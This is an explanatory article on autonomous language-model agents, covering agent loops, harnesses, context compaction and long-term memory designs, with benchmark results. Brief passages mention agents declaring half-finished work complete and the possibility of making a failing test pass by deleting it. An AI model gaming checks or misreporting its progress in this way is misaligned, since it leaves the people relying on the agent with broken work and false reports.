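# Autonomous language-model agents in open-ended environments: memory, planning and the safety of independent operation

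## What an autonomous language-model agent is

An autonomous language-model agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by having a language model choose an action, carrying that action out, and repeating the process until the work is done. The model is the same kind that runs a chatbot. It receives text and produces more text. A chatbot shows this text to a person, but an agent's software carries out any requests in it, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email, and returns the results to the model so that it can choose again. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that helps someone draft an email with an agent that can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it.

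Most of the difficulty comes from running such a program for hours or days while nobody watches each step. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that models which solve research-level reasoning problems in one go still fail at long jobs in ways a junior engineer would not. They lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job complete, or drift away from the goal. Models have become very good at single steps, but agents built on them still cannot be relied on to complete long tasks, and Chen, Wang and Qu call this shortfall the horizon gap. Research on the problem is very new, and in most of the survey's categories 58 to 77 percent of the papers date from 2026.

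### The loop

A language model by itself cannot open a file or retain information between calls, so the text it receives must include anything it needs from earlier calls. A fairly short program can turn it into an agent.

Suppose a hotel's booking software has a function that counts the nights in a stay, and one of its automatic tests fails. A programmer tells an agent to fix it. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts together a text containing some general instructions, the task, and a list of tools with the format for requesting each one. Here the tools run commands, read files and change files. The run might then go like this:

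1. The harness sends the text to the model. The model produces a line of reasoning (look at the failure first) and a tool call, meaning a structured request, to run the test.
2. The harness runs the test and adds the output to the text. For a stay from 28 February to 2 March 2028, the test expects three nights and the function returned two.
3. The harness sends the longer text back. The model requests the file that contains the function, and the harness adds its contents.
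4. The file has a table of month lengths that gives February 28 days, with no rule for leap years. The model requests an edit, and the harness saves it.
5. The model requests the test again. It passes.
6. The model produces a closing message with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the run.

Each of the agent's steps depends on the result of the one before, so nobody could have written that sequence in advance. A script that always edits the same line would fail if the fault were somewhere else. Engineers call the full record of reasoning, tool calls and results a trajectory.

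If a run ends only when the model produces a closing message, it may end too early or never, so harnesses usually add a limit on steps, time or money. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave the loop its familiar form, used a "finish" action to submit an answer. One variant also limited runs to seven steps for one set of questions and five for another, then switched to a different method when it reached the limit.

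### The loop in symbols

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations. The first gives the agent's action and the second gives its memory afterwards:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The subscript t counts steps. The input xₜ is the latest information to arrive, such as a user's message or a tool's output. Mₜ is everything the agent has stored so far, and the function R retrieves the parts relevant to xₜ. gₜ denotes the current goals. The policy π, usually a language model with its prompt, maps the input, the retrieved memory and the goals to an action aₜ. The environment then returns feedback oₜ, sometimes with a reward-like signal rₜ that indicates how well the step went. Finally, the function U updates the memory.

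In step 4 of the hotel example, x is the text of the file, R(M, x) retrieves the earlier test output, g is the instruction to fix the test, a is the edit, and o is the confirmation that the file has changed. The confirmation becomes the next input. The first clear reward-like signal comes one step later, when the test passes.

The simplest agent has a trivial memory, in which U appends each new item and R returns everything. The notation of Yao and colleagues describes such a memory, since their policy chooses an action from a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the whole history of observations and actions. They added free text, which they call thoughts, to the set of possible actions. A thought only adds to the context, without changing the outside world or returning an observation. The agent can use thoughts to break a goal into parts, extract the useful fact from a long tool result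 or track progress.

Du argues that for longer work, U should summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete entries, as well as append them. Du's example is an assistant that debugs a large codebase over a week of sessions. Without memory, it relearns the folder layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. But the agent's actions determine what it stores, and what it stores shapes its later actions, so one bad entry can mislead it for many steps.

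The agent needs a memory because it never sees the full state of the world, only what its tools return. The agent in the example read the file in step 3 and proceeds as though the file hasn't changed, although a colleague may have saved a new version since. Another part of the booking system may already add the missing leap day to the bill, in which case the agent's otherwise correct fix will overcharge guests. Mathematicians call such a setting a partially observable Markov decision process. The next state of the world depends on the current state and the action, but the decision-maker receives only partial evidence about the state. Classical methods keep a belief state, a summary of the evidence so far that they revise by the rules of probability. A language-model agent instead uses Mₜ, which holds notes, summaries and stored records, with no comparable guarantee that the result is sound.

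### Model and harness

The policy in the first equation is mostly the model. The rest of the system is the harness, which, according to Chen and colleagues, includes the control loop, the sandbox (an isolated environment where tools run), memory reads and writes, the logic for retrying after errors, and the coordination of any sub-agents. They use the word "agent" only for the model and its prompting, though it commonly refers to the model and harness together.

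When the model in the hotel example requests a test run, it only produces text. The harness determines whether anything runs, in which folder, with which passwords and for how long. It can also block a request or hold it until a person approves, regardless of the model's output.

The same survey reports that a model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish. But Chen and colleagues list as unsolved how much of this ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. A success rate on agent tasks therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model won't necessarily achieve the same rate in a different harness.

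### Long tasks, large windows and lasting memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish between "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory", which people who write about agents often use almost interchangeably. A task's horizon is the number of successive decisions or actions it requires. A model's context length is the amount of text, counted in tokens (word pieces), that it can take into account at one time. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available in a later one.

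An agent with a small context window can work through a task that takes thousands of steps, even if the model never receives more than a few pages at once. If the hotel company wants 600 tests repaired, the agent can repair them one by one and keep a checklist in a file, while the harness replaces old output with short summaries (a technique called compaction).

A large context window does not give a model long-term memory. The model might read the company's entire codebase on Friday, but if the harness starts Monday's session with an empty context, none of it carries over. An assistant can also have long-term memory without ever facing a long task, for example if it stores its user's preferred date format and applies it whenever the user asks a one-line question.

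Confusing an agent's context window with its memory leads to bad purchases, since a bigger window may not fix a memory problem. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks span several interdependent sessions. Replacing an agent that actively managed its memory with one that relied only on a long context cut the completion rate from over 80 percent to roughly 45 percent.

("Time horizon" sounds like another name for a task's horizon, but it measures the agent: the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.)

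### From ReAct to personal agents

Yao and colleagues got their main results without any special training. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, between one and six worked examples in which a person had written out thoughts, actions and observations, and then set it new problems. It beat systems that had learned by imitation or trial and error by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online store. Results with a small Wikipedia search tool were mixed. The model got 27.4 percent of the multi-step HotpotQA questions exactly right, against 29.4 percent when it reasoned without tools, but on the fact-checking set FEVER it scored 60.9 percent with the tool and 56.3 percent without.

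In a manual review of 200 HotpotQA trajectories, invented facts or reasoning caused 56 percent of the failures without tools and none of the failures with tools. But 47 percent of the failures with tools were reasoning errors, including cases in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

*ReAct* credited its gains to interleaving thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. It attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could hurt performance. This weakens *ReAct* as evidence that language models can plan. It matters much less to the use of the thought-action loop for connecting a model to tools, and later systems kept that loop.

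The wider public learned of the idea through AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released on 30 March 2023. The user entered a name, a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals. The program then ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with access to the web and to files, and the user paid for every step. AutoGPT became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also became notorious for attempting the same sub-task endlessly, because it kept no adequate record of what it had already done.

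OpenAI introduced "function calling", a standard format for tool calls, in 2023, and Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside services, in late 2024. Programming was a good early use for agents, probably because tests reveal mistakes within seconds and programmers can undo bad changes. OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

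In September 2026 two large companies began marketing autonomous agents to people who do not program. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, at first for adults in the United States. According to ABC News, Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that also holds the user's data, and people use it through its own app or WhatsApp. Meta advertises that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate for its user and take on goals as long as a yearlong exercise plan. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada after a month and a half. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which relies on internal data from the weeks after the launch, reports that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

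OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one. Cost had been the obstacle. According to Forlini, OpenAI reduced it partly by routing different tasks, since November, to different models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch. The model running a Dot therefore changes with the task, though the user still deals with the same Dot.

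### Open-ended settings and degrees of autonomy

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with a criterion that someone can check. A fixed benchmark is a collection of such tasks. Every HotpotQA question has a reference answer, and the program that *ReAct* used for those questions allowed three kinds of action. The failing hotel test is nearly as tidy, since the programmer knows before the run starts what success will look like. (An agent could also get rid of the failure by deleting the test, so even this criterion only approximates what the programmer wants.)

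An open-ended environment has no complete list of the situations and tasks that may arise, and often no fixed end. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises this kind of work. A Dot can watch many websites for apartments that suit the user's budget and preferences, or help build a website for a side business and then keep looking for leads as the business grows. There is no test for whether the business has enough leads. The sites change, and the user's wishes may too, so someone still has to judge whether the work so far is good and whether it should continue.

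Autonomy is a matter of degree. It depends on who sets the goal, who approves the actions, and how long the agent runs before a person checks on it. The programmer with the failing test sets the goal, may approve each command and sees the result within minutes. AutoGPT had plenty of autonomy despite its limited competence. It took its objective from the user but devised its own sub-tasks, and it did not stop to ask what the user meant.

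Dots show how one product can be highly autonomous in one respect and much less so in another. In an example from OpenAI, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checks the store's price-match policy. Nobody asked it to, so here the agent chose both the goal and the steps, but it starts the refund request only once the user approves. Similarly, subscribers in the US can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

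## Working within a limited context window

Unless the harness removes something, the text that the model receives grows with every step, and a long enough run will fill any window. Sometimes a few steps are enough. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a worked example that Anthropic publishes for developers, describes an agent that compared eight organisms biologists use to study ageing, reading a review of about 41,000 tokens on each. The agent finished after five calls to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. By then the context had reached 335,279 tokens, 96 percent of them from the reviews. This fit within Sonnet 4.6's million-token window, but with a 200,000-token window the run would have stopped after the third call, before the model received the last four reviews.

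### Why a bigger window only helps so much

A model processes the whole context on every call. In that five-call run, it processed about a million tokens in total, three times the size of the final context. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples its cost. Providers cache the repeated part and charge less for it, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

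Models also use information less well as the input grows. An early finding from 2023 goes by the name "lost in the middle". As Du summarises it, models recalled information from the centre of a long input less reliably than information near the beginning or end. In July 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. (All three work at Chroma, which makes a search database, and such a database is worth more if long inputs work badly.)

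Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) gives two reasons why a language model's performance declines as its context grows. The model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and its training data contain more short sequences than long ones. The decline is gradual, with no fixed length at which a model fails.

The 2025 tests may overstate the problem for current models, because none of those 18 models is near the frontier now. An engineer at Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6 was substantially better than its predecessor at retrieving information from long contexts. But Anthropic still warns developers in *Compaction*, the documentation for a feature of its 2026 models, that models struggle to stay focused across a long history.

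### Deleting, summarising and writing things down

The crudest remedy is a sliding window, in which the harness keeps the most recent turns and deletes the rest. This requires no extra model calls, but the agent loses everything in the deleted turns, including the task description unless the harness always keeps it in the context.

Clearing old tool results is more selective. The harness replaces the body of each old result with a short placeholder but leaves the model's reasoning and the record of the call. The model can still see that it opened a file, and can open it again. Repeating a call works well for local files and less well for a slow service that limits requests. In Isabella He's test, clearing held the context to a peak of 173,137 tokens. The trigger was only 30,000 tokens, but the harness also had to keep the four latest results, and four reviews alone came to 164,000 tokens,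 so a rule that counts results doesn't guarantee a small context.

Compaction shortens everything, including the reasoning and the conversation with the user. The harness prompts a model to summarise the trajectory, replaces the trajectory with the summary and carries on. By default, Anthropic asks for anything that would help continue the work, such as the current state, the next steps and what the agent has learned. In the ageing example, compaction reduced roughly 333,000 tokens to about 2,800.

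Isabella He then searched that summary for six details. It contained all three central facts, such as the 18-day lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures from the reviews' appendices. The test covered only one summary and was designed with this result in mind. A request to preserve every effect size might have saved some of the figures, but the developer would have to know in advance what will matter.

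Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that it is hard to predict which tokens later steps will need, and that the harness can recover discarded tokens only if it has stored them. Anthropic's hosted agents therefore write every event to a log outside the window, and the harness can fetch any part of it. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's account of a similar system, describes compacting the context when it fills 80 percent of the window and saving the old context as a file that the agent can open. I expect such a copy to help most when the summary at least hints at what is missing, since the agent otherwise has little reason to look for it.

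An agent can also take notes as it works. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (2025) describes a setup for programming in which the agent spends its first session preparing the project and listing the features to build. It starts each later session with an empty context window, so it catches up by reading its notes in claude-progress.txt and the project's git history (the record of saved changes to the code). It then makes some progress and updates the notes for the next session.

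Notes can save an agent a lot of reading. In a two-session version of the ageing task, the agent's notes on four reviews came to about 3,000 tokens. With these notes, the agent read only the other four reviews in the second session, and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens, compared with 333,977 when it had no notes and read all eight. The agent loses whatever it leaves out of its notes. Notes that have to stay accurate for months raise further problems of long-term memory.

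Finally, an agent can give a subagent with its own empty context window a self-contained job, such as finding every place where the code calls a certain function. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Only the summary enters the main agent's context, though the subagent's tokens still cost money. The main agent never sees the dead ends or most of the evidence, so it has little to check the summary against.

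### A token budget for 500 steps

The hotel company's agent, for example, is working through its 600 broken tests on a model with a 200,000-token window. The harness sends 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, and each step adds 1,500 tokens. Compaction starts once the context passes 150,000 tokens, Anthropic's default threshold (the minimum is 50,000). Each summary is 3,000 tokens long.

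The first 97 steps add 145,500 tokens and bring the context to 150,500. Compaction then cuts it to 8,000. After each compaction, the agent takes 95 steps to pass the threshold again, so further compactions follow after steps 192, 287, 382 and 477.

Suppose the output of step 1 included a code comment explaining that the billing system adds the leap day itself. By step 500, the context has been summarized five times. Only the first summary drew on the original text, and each later one drew on the summary before it, because compaction treats an old summary like any other part of the context.

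If each pass had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping the comment, it would have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of surviving all five. At 80 percent per pass, the chance would be 33 percent. Real passes are probably not independent, since a detail that stood out once is likely to stand out again. Du calls the gradual loss "summarization drift" and expects it to remove rare details first, even important ones. A rule that the user mentioned only once could be lost in the same way.

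A million-token window would hold this whole run without compaction, since the context would reach 755,000 tokens by the end. But the model would process about 190 million tokens across 500 calls, compared with about 39 million with compaction.

### OneDayAgent

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, combine several of these methods in a harness for everyday requests, such as researching a topic online and then editing a slide deck. Despite the name, they capped runs at two hours, and the average with their best model was 54 minutes. A run goes as follows:

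1. The harness saves the user's original request and has the model split it into at most six subtasks.
2. The model works on one subtask at a time in an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls. It can search the web and academic databases, run code, edit files, and analyse or generate images.
3. The harness shortens bulky results before they enter the context. It reduces searches to snippets and files to previews, and for long web pages it supplies a summary with a limited amount of the original text.
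4. If the context reaches 90 percent of its budget, the harness compacts the older rounds. The system instructions, the original request and the latest rounds stay as they were. If the context still approaches the hard limit, the harness deletes low-value history by fixed rules.
5. At the end of a subtask, the harness passes on a short answer and the names of any files produced. It leaves the detailed record behind.
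6. After the last subtask, the model assembles the final product, and a verifier compares it with the original request. If something is missing, the model repairs that part and the verifier checks again.

In one run, a user asked the agent to revise a presentation about the language of flowers, using text from Wikipedia and a new picture. The agent collected the material in one subtask, but the next subtask, editing the slides, failed with a file error. The verifier detected that there was no presentation, and the repair step produced one from the collected material without repeating the research.

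Zheng and colleagues tested the harness on AgentIF-OneDay, a benchmark of 104 tasks from work, study and daily life. Another language model grades the results from 0 to 1. They ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with and without the division into subtasks and the final check.

| Harness | Mean score | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task | Perfect scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 52 |
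| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 54 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 51 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 58 |

The final check seems more efficient than the subtasks, since it improved results as much and added about two minutes. Using both raised the score by five points but nearly doubled the time, and on 17 tasks the version with only the final check scored higher than the full harness.

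The experiment does not measure how much context management added to the score, because Zheng and colleagues left it on in every version. Without it, the context overflowed or the agent lost track of its state and could not finish. In the full version, 35 of the 104 tasks triggered compaction, and scores did not fall as the number of compactions rose. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that compaction was harmless, because the tasks differed in other ways too.

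### How much is the harness and how much the model?

The same study also kept the harness fixed and changed the model. Scores ranged from 0.613 with the small Qwen3.6-27B to 0.821 with GLM-5.2, a difference of 21 points, compared with five points for the two harness features. This comparison is weak evidence about models and harnesses in general, because the models ranged from 9 billion to 744 billion parameters, while even the barest harness kept its tools and context management.

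A comparison with OpenAI's Codex, a commercial product, is just as hard to interpret. Codex, running GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, scored 0.664, well below GLM-5.2 in the simplest version of OneDayAgent, but it also spent less than six minutes per task, compared with almost 28 for GLM-5.2.

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that training the model helps. Liu and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the results of research papers, a job that can take 12 hours. Training on long trajectories, cut into overlapping pieces that fitted the window, raised the average run from 115 turns to 733. It also raised the score on PaperBench, a benchmark for this kind of work, from 38.6 to 55.9, and further training by trial and error brought the score to 62.6. So a model can learn to keep working productively for much longer. But every piece began with the task and the paper,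 which the training software kept in place while it trimmed later material, so the model was learning to work with a particular way of managing context. Liu and colleagues also changed the harness, for instance by disabling the tool for ending a task during the early part of the run.

The most vivid example of the harness's effect is the Anthropic engineer's system for building whole applications. A planner agent expands a request of a few sentences into a specification, a second agent writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the result like a user and reports faults. The engineer asked both a single agent and the full system for a program for making retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5 in each case. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to input. The full system's games were playable, at over 20 times the cost. This was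 only one request, and the engineer who built the system judged the results, but whether a game responds to input can be checked objectively.

Later models made some of that harness unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, which Anthropic's engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction did not stop this, so they used full resets, in which a fresh agent with an empty window takes over from a handoff file. Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up this way, so the resets were not needed. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the programming into separate stages. The agent built a music production program in a run that took about four hours and cost $124, and its programming stayed coherent for over two hours without those stages. The evaluator still found real gaps, including a recording button that did not work.

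The harness therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of an agent's ability on long tasks. A component helps when the model can't do the task reliably without it, and the next model may no longer need it. To measure the harness's contribution properly, researchers would have to run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks, at equal cost. Context management has proved harder to remove than the other components. Anthropic's simplified harness still relied on automatic compaction, and Zheng and colleagues could not get their agent to finish without something similar.

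## Memory that lasts between sessions

Suppose the hotel company's agent finishes its 600 tests in March, and the harness discards the context. In June a programmer asks the agent to change how the booking software prices long stays. The agent still needs the information that the billing system adds the leap day itself. An earlier session must have stored this fact outside the context window, the fact must still be true, and the agent must find it among everything else in the store.

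### From writing to deletion

The harness can store every message and tool result. This loses nothing, but most of the store will be directory listings and passing tests. Or a model can summarize what seems useful in a single sentence, such as "Billing adds the leap day, so booking code shouldn't." That sentence is quick to reread, but it doesn't record how or when the agent learned this.

The simplest store is a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session, like the progress notes of Anthropic's coding agents. When there is too much to read, many systems use a vector store. An embedding model converts each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and a search returns the entries closest to the query. Du notes that vector stores can hold millions of records but can only find what is most similar, not what caused what. A database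 can answer exact questions, such as which services failed in the last seven days, provided someone designed the right fields in advance. A graph stores things and the relations between them, so the agent can follow a link from the billing system to the team that maintains it.

Retrieval also needs a good query, and the user's latest message often isn't one. "Why did that crash?" resembles other complaints about crashes more than it resembles the crash log from two sessions ago. Some systems therefore have a model rewrite the question before searching.

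When the billing team removes its leap-day correction in September, the store can overwrite the old entry, or it can add a new one and leave the agent to work out which is current. The store may delete entries under a fixed rule, on the model's judgement or when a user asks for personal data to be removed. A rule that deletes entries after 90 days without use would suit most of the hotel's store but would also delete the leap-day entry, which the agent needs about once every four years.

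Researchers borrow three terms from psychology for what a store contains:

- **Episodic memory** records particular events: on 3 March the test for a February stay failed, and a leap-year rule fixed it.
- **Semantic memory** holds general facts. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on three occasions, and the agent stores "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".
- **Procedural memory** holds ways of doing things, such as a tested script that resets the hotel's test database. A skill library is a collection of these.

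Turning episodes into general facts is the hard part. Most systems either apply a rule written by the developer or periodically prompt a model for a summary. Du considers both methods fragile and hard to check.

### Scoring memories in a simulated village

An early and influential retrieval rule comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They built a village of 25 characters, all run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character had a memory stream, a list of timestamped sentences about what it had perceived, done or planned. Before the model chose an action or answered a question, the harness scored every entry:

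score = recency + importance + relevance

(The general formula gives each term a weight, but Park and colleagues set all three to 1.)

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the entry. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the entry is created, such as 2 for tidying a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the query, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The harness then rescales each term to between 0 and 1 across all entries, using (x − min) / (max − min), and puts as many of the top entries into the prompt as will fit.

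For example, suppose someone asks the character Tom whether there is a Valentine's Day party, and the prompt has room for only one more of his memories, with two candidates. The harness last retrieved the oldest entry in his memory stream 48 hours ago and the newest just now. Importance ranges from 1 to 10, and similarity to the question from 0.70 to 0.90.

| | Isabella told Tom about the party | Tom plans to discuss the election with Isabella at the party |
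| --- | --- | --- |
| Last retrieved | 24 hours ago | 1 hour ago |
| Recency, raw → scaled | 0.887 → 0.47 | 0.995 → 0.98 |
| Importance, raw → scaled | 6 → 0.56 | 5 → 0.44 |
| Relevance, raw → scaled | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.84 → 0.70 |
| Score | 1.93 | 2.12 |

The plan scores higher than the memory that answers the question. These numbers are invented to illustrate a mistake that occurred in the experiment, where Tom said he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there.

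Because of the scaling, an unrelated old memory can change which of two recent ones the model receives. A decay of 0.995 takes off only 11 percent over a whole day, but rescaling over two days stretches the gap between Tom's memories to 0.51. If his stream also contained an entry last retrieved 30 days ago, that gap would shrink to 0.11, and the first memory would outscore the second by 0.20. Each retrieval also restarts an entry's decay, so an entry that is often retrieved stays near the top whether or not it is still true.

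With retrieval alone, the characters generalised poorly. When Klaus, a student, had to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with, he picked the neighbour he met most often, though they only ever passed each other in the dormitory. Park and colleagues therefore added a reflection step, which runs when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. This happened two or three times a game day. The harness sends the model the latest 100 entries and asks for three questions that those entries could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then asks the model for general insights and the entries that support them. The insights go into the stream with pointers to their evidence, and later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

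In a test of these parts, 100 people ranked how believable the characters' answers were with and without them. On a scale like the one used to rate chess players, the full system scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 with no access to the stream. Losing the stream's observations caused the largest drop. But all versions answered from memories that the full system had collected, so the experiment doesn't show how a village without reflection would have developed. Believable answers could also be false, as when one character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the economist of the same name.

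### Letting the model manage its own memory

The agents in the village used fixed rules to choose what to retrieve. In *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), the model chooses. The design comes from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do.

The context window is the fast memory. It holds fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Two other stores sit outside the window. Recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage is a searchable database for longer texts. The model moves information between these tiers with tool calls. When the context reaches a threshold, such as 70 percent of the window, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. At 100 percent, the harness removes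 enough messages to free about half the window and replaces them with a summary. The model can still search for the originals, which it can't do after plain compaction.

Packer and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions about five earlier conversations. It answered 32.1 percent correctly when given only a summary of them, and 92.5 percent when it could search the full record through MemGPT. Each conversation had about a dozen messages, so at the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, the whole history was about 3,000 tokens, which any current model could read in full. The result is good evidence that searching the full record beats relying on a summary, but little evidence on whether search beats putting the whole history in the model's context. MemGPT later became a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

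An agent can also store criticism of its own work. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator scores each attempt at a task, and a language model then reads the score and the record of the attempt and writes an account of what went wrong. The next attempt starts with that account in its context. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reuses the method and, like Shinn and colleagues, keeps only three accounts to save tokens. The method depends on a correct diagnosis. If a test fails because the server was down, but the model attributes the failure to its own correct edit, the next attempt will avoid the right fix. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) warns that such reflections can keep reinforcing a poor approach.

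Neither method trains the model to manage memory. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Their model has six memory tools. Three add, update and delete entries in long-term memory, and three retrieve entries into the context, summarise parts of the context or filter them out. Each training run has three stages:

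1. The model receives information in casual conversation and can store any of it.
2. The harness clears the context but keeps the long-term memory, then sends irrelevant messages.
3. The model receives a question whose answer depends on the information from the first stage.

Since the original conversation is gone, the model can use only what it stored. Training compares several runs of the same task and gives every action in a run the same value, (r − μ) / σ, where r is the run's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a run that scores 0.7 gets +1, and training makes all its actions more likely, including the early decision to store a fact. This also rewards any useless entries the run stored, so Yu and colleagues add a reward for the quality of the memories.

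Two models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, were trained only on HotpotQA questions and tested on five benchmarks, including household tasks and simulated science experiments. The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 28.0 without memory, 33.4 with memory tools but no training, and 42.0 after training. The best competing memory system reached 37.1. The skill carried over to tasks unlike those in training, but a frontier model may not gain as much. Training mostly taught Qwen2.5-7B to store more. Its additions to memory rose from 0.92 to 1.64 per run, but it deleted something in at most one run in twelve.

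The other model, Qwen3-4B, scored lower with two of the four competing systems, LangMem and a graph-based version of Mem0, than it did with no memory at all.

### MemoryArena

Older memory tests consist of questions about past conversations, and on some of these tests current systems answer nearly all the questions correctly. But an agent that can recite a fact may still fail to use it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use what they remember, with 701 tasks that are each a chain of about seven subtasks on average. The harness runs each subtask as a separate session, and later sessions depend on earlier ones.

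In the shopping tasks, an agent buys six products one after another, and each must suit the earlier purchases. In the travel tasks, one person's itinerary is fixed, and five to eight others join with requests such as a hotel rated higher than another traveler's. The search tasks add one condition at a time to a question, and the mathematics and physics tasks follow the steps of a proof or derivation from a research paper.

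He and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with several kinds of memory. One version had its whole history in the context, others used memory systems such as MemGPT, and the rest searched stored records by keyword or embedding. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent reached the final goal, for a selection of these versions.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
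| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history in context | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| MemGPT | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

External memory helped most in the search tasks, whose records average over 120,000 tokens. Overall, though, the dedicated memory systems were slower than the plain history and did slightly worse. Small differences in the averages mean little, since there are only 20 physics tasks and each one moves the average by a full point.

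In these results, no system averaged more than 20 percent, and the long context beat the managed memories. This contradicts the MemoryArena figures that Du cites, which are over 80 percent with managed memory and roughly 45 percent with a long context.

Better storage would fix only part of the problem, because the agent struggled to work out what followed from information it already had. He and colleagues also gave the agent the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short notes on how to proceed. Success rose from 26 to 42 percent in mathematics, but only from 6 to 11 percent in search and from zero to 5 percent in travel. In the ordinary travel tasks, even with the whole history in context, the agent satisfied 48 percent of requests that depended on no earlier traveller's plan, but only 15 percent of those at the end of a four-link chain of dependent plans.

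A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did somewhat better but still completed no travel tasks. Both models are now well behind the best models, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date.

Some of the difficulty also comes from the tasks. The first step in one search chain is to find a person whose first degree is from a different university than their later ones, which fits a very large number of people. The agent answered Barack Obama, stored this answer, and checked the remaining conditions against him. The full question was about a co-author of a recent scientific paper, but the agent still gave Obama as its final answer, with 95 percent confidence. A better agent would have stored the first answer as a guess.

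### When memory makes an agent worse

An agent often retrieves text that resembles its query but doesn't help. In one of the shopping tasks, the agent had bought a compact soundbar, which was incompatible with low-profile wall mounts according to the instructions. When the agent went to buy the mount, the keyword search returned the compatibility notes, which shared many words with the query, but not the record of the soundbar purchase, so the agent bought a low-profile mount.

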